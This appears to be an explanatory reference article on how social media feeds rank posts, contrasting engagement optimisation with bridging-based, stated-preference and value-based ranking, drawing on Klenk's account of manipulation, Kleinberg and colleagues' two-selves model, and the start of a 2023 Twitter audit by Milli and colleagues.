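# Bridging-based and stated-preference ranking as alternatives to engagement optimisation

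## How do feeds rank posts, and why replace engagement as the goal?

Engagement-based ranking orders the posts in a social media feed by how likely each user is to click, like, reply, share or keep watching. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) all use some form of it. Critics object that it ignores why people act, so a furious reply can raise a post as much as a grateful one. Researchers and several platforms have therefore tried ranking posts by other evidence, mainly what users say they value and whether people who usually disagree with each other approve of the same post.

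### From millions of posts to one screen

A recommender system picks and orders the posts in a feed. Platforms keep many details private, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the common design from company blog posts, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents. Automated filters first remove posts in banned categories. A fast, rough model then narrows the remaining posts, which may number in the millions, to about 500 candidates that might interest the user. Google gives a similar account of YouTube, where this step reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A slower, more accurate model scores each candidate, and the system sorts them by score. Finally, the system adjusts the order for variety, so that one author or news story doesn't fill the screen.

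The platform's goal enters at the scoring step. For each candidate post, machine-learning models trained on records of past behaviour estimate the probability that the user would take each of several actions on seeing it. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reduces this task to one question: how did similar users engage with similar posts? The system multiplies each probability by a weight for how much the platform values that action, then adds up the results.

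Suppose a platform tracks only replies and likes, and gives a reply a weight of 10 and a like a weight of 1. (All the numbers here are invented.) For post A, the models predict a 0.10 chance of a reply and a 0.05 chance of a like. For post B, they predict 0.01 and 0.20.

- Post A: 10 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.05 = 1.05
- Post B: 10 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.20 = 0.30

Post A ranks first even though the user is four times as likely to like post B. That order depends on the weights. If the platform cut the reply weight below about 1.7, B would overtake A with no change in anyone's behaviour. Weights can also be negative. If the platform added a "see fewer posts like this" button with a weight of −50, and the user had a 0.02 chance of pressing it on A and no chance of pressing it on B, A's score would drop by a full point to 0.05, below B's. Engineers can check the predicted probabilities against what users go on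 to do, but the weights are choices about what counts as a good outcome, which more accurate predictions can't settle.

The invented probabilities are higher than real ones usually are. By Narayanan's figures, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The lopsided weights are realistic, though. In March 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets (or 54 likes), and a reply that the tweet's author answered for 75 retweets. Twitter soon revised the published file, and platforms adjust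 such weights often. In August 2026 X released much more code, this time with the parameters that weight the different signals, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted on Slashdot. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog analysis of X's 2026 code, counts about sixty separate predictions per post, including muting, blocking, reporting and seconds spent looking.

An engagement objective is a ranking goal built from predictions of this kind. No real platform uses one alone. Thorburn and colleagues found that the formulas also contain terms that penalise, for example, probable low-quality news and pages built mainly to carry advertisements. Companies also pursue engagement outside the formula. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms, separates four levels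 of objective, from the top down: the company's headline figures, such as daily active users; the measures on which it judges a team over six to twelve months; the measures that decide whether a change launches after a test of a week or two; and the ranking formula itself. A platform that took clicks out of its formula could therefore still pursue them by launching only those changes that raise clicks in a two-week test.

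### The case for ranking on behaviour

Platform companies want revenue and users who return, and perhaps users who are glad they came. These aims don't help a recommender system choose the next post for a particular person, because nobody has a good way to trace a year of loyalty back to a single post. According to Narayanan, platforms use engagement as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about, because the system receives feedback on every post it shows. On platforms funded by advertising, engagement is closely linked to revenue. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an expert report on recommender systems, points out that more time on the platform means more advertisements seen and more data for targeting them.

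A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from what the person does, such as clicking or watching. A stated preference is what a person reports wanting or valuing when asked, usually in a survey. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes engagement-based ranking as optimising for revealed preferences, since it treats a user's engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it. Some engineers defend this assumption on principle, arguing that users show what they want by what they do, and that a company is being paternalistic if it overrules them with its own idea of quality.

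Engagement data has practical advantages that critics sometimes understate. It costs almost nothing to collect and arrives within moments of a post's appearance. Narayanan roughly calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves records on over half a million videos. A survey reaches only a small fraction of users and posts. Behaviour is also hard to misreport, in the sense that watching a ten-minute documentary takes ten minutes, while claiming to like documentaries takes almost no time. However, automated accounts and organised groups can manufacture clicks, and a small share of users produces most of the engagement on many platforms. Some actions also carry a lot of information. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe reported that bookmarks, follows and long comments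 tend to predict whether a user will keep coming back better than quick taps do.

Experiments support the commercial case for ranking. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed from 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Tom Cunningham, the first author of the workshop paper, estimated in *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) that ranked feeds raise the number of people who use a platform on a given day by between 1% and 9% in the long run. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the ranked feeds also included quality terms and most of the chronological ones kept some filters. The experiments also measured effects only on viewers, not on what people chose to post. They show that feeds ranked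 on the usual mixture of signals keep people on the platform, which could be because people value them or because they find it hard to stop.

Going back to chronological order doesn't remove the problem of choosing a goal, because sorting by time is itself a ranking rule. It favours whoever posts most, as Aviv Ovadya argued in the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022). In the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably in part because it dropped the parts of the ranking formula that measured quality along with those that measured engagement. Some legislation still treats the chronological feed as the better default. More than 75 bills on social media algorithms came before legislatures in 35 US states in 2023 and 2024.

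### What clicks leave out

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, trace the problem to the revealed-preference assumption itself, and say it would remain even if a platform sincerely wanted to make its users happy. In their example, a party host sees that a guest has finished a bowl of chips and refills it, and the guest finishes that too but goes home wishing for fewer chips. The host read the behaviour correctly but got the preference wrong, because what the guest wanted in the moment differed from what the guest wanted on reflection. Stray and Hadfield (2023), in *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, make the same point about clickbait, while granting that clicks hold useful information.

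Clicks also come too early to measure some kinds of quality. A reader's immediate reaction is a fair guide to whether a joke is good, but a factual claim can be gripping and false, and the reader usually can't tell when clicking. Cunningham compares this to a market where people buy apples by appearance alone, which would fill up with good-looking, tasteless apples. He also explains how false headlines can attract clicks even if readers aren't foolish. If honest publishers pick their most clickable headline from the true ones, while dishonest publishers pick from every headline they can imagine, the most clickable headlines will be disproportionately false. Readers learn to discount exciting headlines, but because some are true, they still click on some of the false ones.

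Publishers' adjustments of this sort are an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to lose its link with what it measured once people or systems optimise for it. YouTube is a well-documented example. Until 2012 it ranked videos by click-through rate, and clickbait thumbnails, some of them sexualised, spread across the site. YouTube then switched to a goal that included expected watch time. Clicks fell at first and long-term retention rose. Watch time is a better proxy, but it is still a proxy, and similar measures are subject to the same pressure. TikTok gives weight to whether a user watches a video to the end, and Narayanan suggests that this may be why videos under 15 seconds continued to dominate after the platform lifted its length limit.

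Many participants in the workshop reported a negative relationship between engagement and quality across a platform, especially for political and health content. A leaked Facebook analysis from 2019 also found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scale. These correlations could partly reflect how platforms select posts. If a platform penalises poor quality, it shows a poor post only when that post is very engaging, so quality and engagement will be negatively correlated among the posts users see even if they are unrelated in the full pool. Cunningham and colleagues raise this problem themselves, but say that participants still thought the evidence was sufficient.

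Randomised tests show that a ranking change's early effect on engagement can later reverse. Facebook removed some quality terms from the feed ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, viewing around 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and passed that of the comparison group by three months. Relying on the results at three weeks would have led to the wrong decision in both cases.

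Platforms therefore have a commercial motive to correct some of engagement's failures, and they have acted on it, but the motive does not cover every kind of post. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content, which tends to drive users away in the end, from what he calls sensitive content, such as abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics. Sensitive content often keeps users coming back, and platforms often lose some users when they demote it, so measuring retention better would not remove it. Surveys have sometimes found users fairly positive about such posts, yet Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limits of Facebook's rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content," a pattern he called natural. Milli and colleagues' 2023 audit of Twitter likewise found that users did not prefer the political tweets that its ranking algorithm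 selected. Moehring and colleagues reply to Zuckerberg that creators learn from ranking what to make, so the supply of borderline posts is partly a product of the design. Ovadya extends the worry to politicians and journalists, who also compete for attention in the feed.

A more basic complaint is that an engagement score does not reflect a user's reasons, the considerations that count, for that user, in favour of reading or believing something. In the worked example, post A's 0.10 chance of a reply might come from a user who wants to thank the author, correct a lie or vent at a stranger, and the score is 1.05 in all three cases. If the philosopher Michael Klenk is right that manipulation consists in seeking effective influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the person influenced, then engagement is a morally as well as practically defective goal.

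### Three proposed replacements

The alternatives put data that does not come from clicks or viewing into the ranking formula. Researchers call such data non-engagement signals.

- Bridging-based ranking rewards content that builds understanding or wins approval across groups that usually disagree, and Community Notes, the programme in which X's users write and rate notes that add context to posts, relies on a bridging algorithm to decide which notes appear.
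- Stated-preference ranking starts from survey questions about particular posts, such as "Is this post worth your time?", and uses the answers of the few people asked to predict how everyone else would answer.
- Explicit-value ranking has users say which general values matter most to them and scores posts against those priorities, as the researchers behind *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) did with a set of basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

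Ziv Epstein, first author of a 2026 study of X users' values and feeds, told Stanford HAI in *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms rely on engagement because it is easy to measure. Approval ratings, survey answers and value scores are harder to collect, and once they determine whose posts get seen, people will have the same motive to chase them as they had to chase clicks. It is still unclear whether a feed built on any of the three would change when a user's reasons changed but their habits did not, or whether it would only replace engagement with another proxy that publishers, campaigners and AI systems can learn to game.

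## What would make a ranking objective responsive to users' reasons?

A ranking objective can fail to reflect users' reasons even if nobody wishes them harm. Since 2020, Michael Klenk has based his account of manipulation on this kind of disregard for people's reasons, with recommender systems among his main examples. Reversing his account gives a rough idea of what an objective would have to do to respond to users' reasons.

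### The indifference view

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, calls influence manipulative when it has a goal and the purpose of revealing reasons to the other person does not explain the choice of method. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, gives a more formal version. An agent M aims to manipulate a person S if and only if:

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something, b, through some method m; and
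- M disregards whether m reveals to S whatever reasons S may have for b.

The disregard concerns the method. A car dealer may know perfectly well that a buyer needs a car and still meet the definition, if he picks his sales pitch because it works and would have picked it even if it showed the buyer nothing. Klenk applies the same counterfactual to push notifications from the meditation app Headspace: would the designers have chosen them if the notifications had revealed no reasons for being mindful? A "yes" points to manipulation. (The 2021 paper prints "no" at this point, which contradicts its own definition and looks like a slip.)

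By contrast, someone who persuades by argument wants to change another person's mind and wants that person to see why the change is reasonable. In the 2020 chapter *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, Klenk also counts appeals to testimony as persuasion, such as telling a smoker that experts agree smoking causes cancer.

Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation*, adopts a reading on which manipulation depends on what the influencer is trying to do, whether or not the other person ends up seeing any reasons. Someone who tries to show people their reasons and fails has not acted manipulatively, while someone who pursues another goal and reveals good reasons by luck has. Klenk takes an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win. Her arguments may be excellent,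 but she would drop them if something else worked better. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, likens this attitude to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, where the speaker doesn't care whether a statement is true, whereas a liar wants the listener to believe something false.

Klenk's main illustration from social media is YouTube's "watch next" system, which aims to get the user to watch another video. The user's reasons don't limit how it does this. If an extremist video is the one most likely to keep a particular person watching, the system offers it, whether or not that person has any reason to watch it.

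YouTube's ranking can count as manipulative even if nobody there wants people to watch extremist videos. Klenk's earlier texts mostly describe what a manipulator intends, which fits software badly. His later ones rely on function, meaning whatever explains why a design is the way it is. A subscription page that makes cancelling difficult has the function of locking customers in, whatever its designer intended. Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, has said that its builders set out to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible, but Klenk thinks that even an admission like this has only a tenuous connection to the effect on any one user. Function is easier to establish than motive, especially in a ranking formula, where anyone who has the list of predicted actions and weights can see what the system selects for.

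Whether publishing a ranking formula makes it less manipulative depends on the account of manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. On that account, X weakened the case against its feed when it published its ranking weights, at least for users who understood them. On Klenk's account, publication changed nothing, because the weights still reward whatever gets a response. He imagines a moderate Republican, Marianne, who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir her up, knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her, and still comes away from the site more resentful. He also objects that if manipulation vanished whenever its target noticed it, preventing manipulation would become the target's job.

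Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a blog post drawn from the philosophy paper "Manipulative Machines", gives another rival account. It holds that a feature of a system is manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency partly explains why the feature is there. The second condition excludes accidents. If a stranger in a restaurant happens to look like a recovering drinker's ex-partner and sets off a craving, the stranger has bypassed the drinker's reason but has not manipulated anyone, because the effect does not explain the stranger's appearance. On this account, engagement ranking would be manipulative when it spreads propaganda that people watch in horrified fascination, but probably not when it recommends a chemistry lecture that students like to finish. Klenk's charge applies to both recommendations,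 since the system chose them on the same grounds. His account is therefore more useful for judging an objective as a whole, while the bypassing account is better for separating its harmful results from its harmless ones.

### Reasons to watch and reasons to believe

Klenk's examples involve two kinds of reason. When he discusses "watch next", the missing reasons are reasons to watch the video. When he discusses recommender systems in the 2023 paper, they are reasons about whom to vote for, what to buy or what to believe. A feed could be responsive to one kind but not the other.

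A good reason to watch a video is different from a good reason to believe it. A nurse who wants to know which vaccine rumours her patients have heard has good reason to watch a video full of false claims, even though it gives her no good reason to believe them. Most people have no reason to spend an hour on a careful lecture on pension law, even if it argues very well for its conclusions. The nurse's reason to watch depends on her work and her plans for the evening, so a platform would have to learn something about her to take it into account. Whether the video supports its claims depends mainly on the video, so a platform could in principle assess that without knowing who is watching.

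Ranking by user surveys aims to capture reasons to watch. Users asked "Is this post worth your time?" are prompted to weigh the post against other things they could be doing, and they can truthfully answer yes about a false post. Rating notes for helpfulness, as Community Notes does, comes closer to capturing reasons to believe, because a note supplies context that bears on whether to accept a post's claim. But raters report what they find helpful, and they can find a note helpful because it embarrasses someone they dislike. Ranking by explicitly stated values also mostly concerns reasons to watch, but users describe their general priorities and the system works out what those imply for each post.

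Klenk's definition involves revealing reasons, and a feed might follow a person's reasons without revealing them. He says that parents who get a child to bed by promising chocolate may care about the child's reasons for sleeping and still act manipulatively, because the chocolate doesn't show the child any of those reasons. A feed that silently selected worthwhile posts might be much the same. But Klenk accepts testimony as a way of giving someone reasons, so a recommendation could plausibly count too, provided that a high position in the feed indicated that this user had reason to look. It can indicate that only if the objective is connected to the user's reasons, so tracking those reasons is the minimum requirement.

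### Four tests

The four tests below are this reference's own, not Klenk's. Three of them follow from supposing that a user's reasons explain why a feed ranked one post above another. For that to be true, the system would need some information about those reasons, the ranking would have to depend on that information, and the operator would have to use it because of its connection with the reasons. The fourth test, resilience, is needed because Klenk judges the influencer. If a platform sincerely adopted a good signal and publishers then corrupted it, the platform might be blameless on his account even though its users were no better off than before.

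- Evidence: does the signal carry information about the user's reasons?
- Sensitivity: would the ranking change if the reasons changed and the habits did not?
- Concern: does the operator use the signal because it tracks reasons, or only where it also serves retention?
- Resilience: does the link between the signal and the reasons survive once people and systems optimise for the signal?

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. Here, it is the probability of seeing a signal when the user has good reason to watch a video, divided by the probability of seeing it when the user doesn't. A ratio of 1 means that the signal carries no information. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people finish 70% of the videos they have good reason to watch and 56% of the others. When asked, they say that 60% of the first group and 15% of the second were worth their time. Finishing a video then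 has a ratio of 70/56 = 1.25, and a favourable answer has a ratio of 60/15 = 4. If the probability that the user had good reason to watch was 50% beforehand, finishing the video raises it to about 56%, and a favourable answer raises it to 80%.

Klenk's 2020 chapter argues that nobody can read off a person's reasons from what that person does, or from what similar people do. Some philosophers think that a person's reasons don't depend on what the person wants, while others think that they depend only on what the person would want after due consideration. Klenk says the conclusion holds on either view. The argument shows that a click is not itself a reason, but a click can still be weak evidence of one, so the argument doesn't rule out behavioural evidence altogether.

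The sensitivity test concerns one person at a time. A signal can be informative about a population and still fail to respond when an individual changes. Age, for instance, predicts an interest in pension advice, but a 60-year-old who has just sorted out her pension doesn't get any younger. The weighted sum behind an engagement score can be written as

score = w₁ · p₁(post, H) + w₂ · p₂(post, H) + …

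where each w is a weight, each p a predicted probability, and H the record of the user's behaviour. Nothing in the formula except H refers to the user. If her reasons change while H stays the same, every term stays the same and so does her feed. A pure engagement objective therefore fails the test by construction. An objective that would respond in such a case is reason-sensitive, and to be so it needs some input besides behaviour, such as an answer, a setting or a stated value.

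For many changes of mind, engagement ranking fails for only a few days, because the user's habits soon change too. Someone who loses interest in football stops watching football clips, H changes, and the ranking changes with it. The failure lasts longer for people whose habits don't follow their reasons, and they have the most to gain from a different objective. Survey ranking doesn't automatically help them. If the platform uses behaviour alone to predict answers for users it hasn't surveyed, the survey term for those users is just another function of H.

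Concern is the test closest to Klenk's own definition. He discusses a nutrition app, Cronometer, that emails new customers to tell them that people who log an activity in their first week usually go on using the app. The email gives the customer a reason. But if the company sends it only because it's the most reliable way to get people to continue, its aim is better described as getting them to continue. Wanting to give customers a reason and wanting to keep them usually produce the same email, so the test requires cases in which the two motives would produce different ones. For a feed, those cases are experiments in which a signal that tracks users' reasons also reduces their visits. Including survey answers in the ranking formula doesn't show which motive the platform has, because it may still launch only the changes that raise daily use.

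The 2020 chapter sets a high standard for concern with users' reasons, on which software that reveals reasons as a means to something else, such as users' trust, still acts manipulatively. It also claims that the aim of maximising engagement necessarily crowds out the aim of revealing reasons, just as nobody can intend both to leave a room and to stay in it. That seems too strong for a real ranking system, because a platform could maximise watch time among only those videos that users had called worth their time, and then both aims would shape the result. A footnote in the 2023 paper tentatively suggests a more reasonable standard, on which revealing reasons need not be the only or main motive, as long as it helps to cause the choice of method and would lead to the same choice in a range of other circumstances. By that standard, a company that wants revenue can pass if it would keep the signal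 despite losing some visits, even if it might drop the signal if the loss were large enough.

Resilience can be tested by repeating the evidence test later. In the invented example, a favourable survey answer initially had a likelihood ratio of 4. If that ratio fell to 1.5 after publishers spent a year learning which posts earn favourable answers, the signal would have lost most of its value, even if the average answer had risen. Goodhart's law gives a general reason to expect some decline, but its size in practice has to be judged from the evidence on gaming.

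### One viewer, four tests

Ruth, a hypothetical user, watches clips of road-rage confrontations in bed until one in the morning. She finishes nearly all of them, and most mornings she wishes she had gone to sleep instead.

Ruth's morning wish may not settle what her reasons are. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, divide philosophical theories of autonomy into two families. On internalist theories, people act autonomously when they act on motives that they recognise as their own. On externalist theories, they must also be able to respond to considerations that make sense from the outside, such as a person's real interest in sleeping. Ruth's case is fairly easy because she disowns the habit and loses sleep because of it, so both kinds of theory count against the clips. They could give different answers about a viewer who lost just as much sleep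 and was happy about it. In that case, a platform that ranks by what people say they value in effect adopts the internalist view.

An engagement objective relies on hundreds of completed views, all of which suggest that Ruth should get more of the same. Bonicalzi and colleagues warn that a recommender system may not distinguish people's real interests from a tendency to keep watching addictively, and that the result can be regret or anger. Asking Ruth whether the clips were worth her time would supply better evidence, though the timing of the question matters. At half past midnight, with another clip loading, she might well say yes. Some economists model such a person as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective, and on that model a survey in the middle of a session could get its answer from the impulsive one.

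To test sensitivity, we can compare Ruth with a driving instructor who watches the same clips at the same hours, finishes the same ones, and collects them for his lessons. Because their records are identical, the engagement objective gives them the same feed despite their opposite reasons. A survey objective can tell them apart if it uses each person's own answers. If neither has been surveyed, and only one in five people with such a record calls the clips worthwhile, the model predicts a 20% chance of a favourable answer for both. That prediction is about right for Ruth but far too low for the instructor, who loses his lesson material because other viewers regret watching the clips.

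Suppose the platform asks Ruth, believes her, and shows her fewer clips. If she watches for twenty minutes less each night but opens the app as often as before, the company loses little, and might keep the change for the sake of long-term retention even if it had no interest in her reasons. It is more informative if she starts opening the app three nights a week instead of seven. A company that then drops the survey term was using her answers only where they also served retention, and it fails the concern test. Ruth can't observe any of this. Anyone assessing the platform would need to know which experiments it ran, how much they reduced visits, and which changes it launched.

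Whether the objective stays responsive to users' reasons depends on the people who make the clips. If favourable answers raise a clip's position, a sensible producer will add fifteen seconds of advice for defensive drivers at the end, and some viewers who would have called the clip a waste of time will feel that they learned something. The answers improve, but Ruth's reasons for being asleep do not change. The system could cause the same drift even if producers changed nothing, by selecting clips that leave people feeling informed whether or not they are.

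These tests have so far concerned Ruth's reasons to watch. If the clips also carried false captions about who caused each confrontation, her completed views wouldn't reveal it, and her survey answers probably wouldn't either, since she has no way to check. A note under the clip would at least address who caused the confrontation. The note would then need to be tested too, by asking whether a helpfulness rating is evidence that it gives readers good reason to doubt the caption, and whether the ratings would change if the note were wrong.

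### Objections to the indifference view

Klenk raises the worry that his account covers too much. It counts most sellers as manipulative, because they don't choose their methods in order to reveal buyers' reasons. It also covers a school that puts fruit where pupils will see it first, and a homeowner who bakes cookies before a viewing to make the house smell pleasant. In 2024 he still described the risk of including too many generative AI systems as a key challenge. He replies that calling conduct manipulative describes it but leaves open whether it is wrong. Manipulating a small child into bed may be perfectly all right, and the most he claims in general is that choosing a method that doesn't reveal reasons is a slight blemish when one that does would work equally well.

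The reply keeps the definition consistent, but it weakens the case against engagement ranking. If manipulation in Klenk's sense is often harmless, then showing that a feed manipulates does not show that it does anything seriously wrong. That conclusion needs further premises. Klenk offers one about autonomy, that people subject to indifferent influence get fewer chances to assess their reasons, which is bad for them on most theories of well-being. One cookie-scented house has a trivial effect, but a feed influences the same person many times a day. This makes the premise more plausible for feeds, though it remains partly an empirical claim. A manipulative formula also does not imply that any particular user is a victim of manipulation. In his 2022 chapter Klenk treats that as a separate question and argues that a person's behaviour counts as manipulated only when an injustice explains it,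 so Ruth would need a further argument to show that the feed had wronged her.

It is also unclear who is indifferent. Software doesn't care about anything, so perhaps only the people who run it can be indifferent in a sense that matters. Klenk allows for manipulation by the software, by its designers using it as a tool, or by both at once, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that the account doesn't yet settle whose motives count. His appeal to function helps, because a formula can have a function without having motives. The Cardiff blog post goes further and calls the algorithm itself the manipulator, but it still places the duty to take precautions on the company, so the practical implications are similar.

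One of Klenk's arguments about software would make the four tests pointless if it succeeded. Klenk suggests in the 2020 chapter that recommender systems grasp only correlations, such as that users aged 25 to 30 tend to like travel. Because these systems can't grasp reasons, they can't aim to reveal them, so their influence on people may be manipulative by necessity. If so, a survey-ranked feed is as manipulative as one ranked by clicks, and no choice of objective could improve matters. But a thermostat doesn't grasp comfort, and it can still make a room comfortable because someone chose and set it for that purpose. Similarly, the operator of a ranking system can select signals because of what they indicate about users' reasons.

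The hardest objection to answer is that a reliable proxy is all anyone can ask for, since nobody has direct access to another person's reasons. A friend who recommends a novel also relies on what you have enjoyed before, and no one calls the friend manipulative for it. This is partly right, and the evidence test allows for it by accepting any signal that carries information. But a friend can take your reasons into account when the proxy is misleading. If you explain that you finished the last three thrillers only because you couldn't sleep, the friend will recommend different books. An engagement objective would keep recommending thrillers, because your reading history is the same.

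One version of the objection survives this reply. Suppose a feed ranked purely by clicks happened, for years, to select the posts its users had reason to see. On Klenk's narrow reading it would still be manipulative, because reasons would play no part in explaining its choices. Its users would have little to complain about, however, and the charge of manipulation would matter mainly as a warning that the match could end without the platform noticing or caring. This suggests treating an operator's concern for users' reasons chiefly as a guide to what it will do when the signal and those reasons diverge. A platform that could point to experiments in which it kept a reason-tracking signal despite some loss of daily use would have answered much of the charge, even if the signal was imperfect.

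## How far do clicks depart from what users say they want?

If people mostly clicked on what they wanted to see, a platform would lose little by ranking on clicks. Theory can show when clicks differ from what users want, and surveys can measure by how much. The most direct measurement is Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, carried out in February 2023 and published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. Overall, users slightly preferred Twitter's ranking to a chronological feed, but they preferred the chronological feed for political content. A feed ranked by users' own survey answers was calmer, though it favoured their own political side.

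### One user, two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues turned their example of the party guest and the chips into a mathematical model in which each user consists of two selves. The impulsive self, which they call system 1, reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self, system 2, thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. All the results depend on the model's assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones.

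The user goes through a stream of posts or videos one at a time, and three properties of the content determine what happens.

- Value, v, is what an item is worth on average to the reflective self while that self is still interested.
- Span, q, is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, later items are worth nothing to it.
- Moreishness, p, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next item, whatever the reflective self would prefer.

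A fourth quantity, W, is the worth of whatever else the user could be doing in the time that one item takes.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self still wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase the reflective self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This lasts another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Adding the phases gives

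expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that v = 3, q = 0.8 and W = 1. The first phase then lasts five items and is worth 10 to the user. The table shows what happens if the platform can change only how moreish the content is.

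| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stops visiting) | 0 |

A platform choosing among these rows by items viewed would pick p = 0.9, where the user watches nearly three times as much as in the first row and gets a tenth of the benefit. If it could choose any value of p, it would choose 10/11, where the user watches 15 items and gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. Slightly beyond that point the user quits, so an engineer tracking engagement would see it climb steadily until a heavy user suddenly left.

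You can't tell from session length whether changes to the content are making users better or worse off. Starting from the first row, suppose engineers double the average visit from five items to ten. If they did this by finding content that holds the user's reflective interest for longer (q = 0.9), the benefit doubles from 10 to 20. If they did it by raising moreishness to 5/6, the benefit halves to 5. Even a volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank posts by the user's past activity would face the same ambiguity.

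Engagement can also mislead when the user has no impulsive self. A short tutorial might have v = 6 and q = 0.5, and a drawn-out series on the same subject v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, with neither of them moreish. The user watches two items of the tutorial for a net benefit of 10, and ten items of the series for a net benefit of 5. People watch more of the series because it takes longer to give them what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is strictly worse for the user than the most useful content, it either is more moreish or has more span and less value.

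### When engagement is a good guide

In the same model, ranking by engagement does little harm if no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. The content that people watch most is then close to the best for them. Kleinberg and colleagues put a limit on the loss. If p never exceeds 0.1, every item's value lies within 0.1 of 3, and a visit to the most useful content would last five items, then maximising engagement reduces the user's benefit by at most about 1.3, out of a possible total of roughly 10.

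These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Engagement is also a good guide when value and span rise together, because a longer visit then means a better one. Moreishness isn't always bad, either. If gripping content also tends to be more worthwhile, so that v = 3 + p in the example, the user does best at a moreishness of about 0.55, with a benefit of about 11.5, compared with 10 if the platform removed everything with impulsive appeal. Similar value and low moreishness are plausible for a site of recipe videos, but much less so for a feed that mixes friends' news, jokes, political arguments and advertisements.

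A platform could find out which situation it is in from a modest number of survey answers. If users' ratings of their visits rise with the length of the visit and then start to fall, the content probably has high value and high moreishness, as it would at p = 0.9 in the table. The platform could also ask users how long they had meant to stay. In the model they want 1/(1 − q) items, so any items beyond that measure moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making regretted time the target, since people who never visit have no regretted time. They also suggest tracking how many people visit, because when moreishness rises, fewer people come, though those who do stay longer.

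Kleinberg and colleagues' model is purely theoretical and probably too optimistic in one respect. It assumes that a user's reflective self correctly predicts the average outcome of a visit and controls whether to open the app, so on average nobody loses by visiting. The model doesn't describe someone who opens the app every night and regrets it most mornings. Kleinberg and colleagues partly cover such cases when they discuss videos embedded elsewhere, which reach people who never chose to open the platform, but they leave habit formation to later work. For habitual users, the gap between engagement and benefit could be wider than the model allows.

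### What 806 Twitter users said about their feeds

Before the audit by Milli and colleagues, it was hard to say whether engagement ranking gave people what they didn't want or what they wanted but couldn't ask for. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, suggested that Twitter amplified toxic tweets because these attract more replies and likes. But users who follow a politician might prefer that politician's angrier tweets and have no setting to request them, and nobody can rule that out without asking them.

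Milli and colleagues published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts, through a paid online research site. Each participant installed a Chrome extension that copied the first ten tweets of their personalised timeline while an overlay hid them. At the same moment, the researchers requested from Twitter the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed, to form a reverse-chronological timeline for comparison. They left out advertisements. The 806 participants completed 1,730 rounds, at most four each. On average, a person's two timelines had 2.35 tweets in common.

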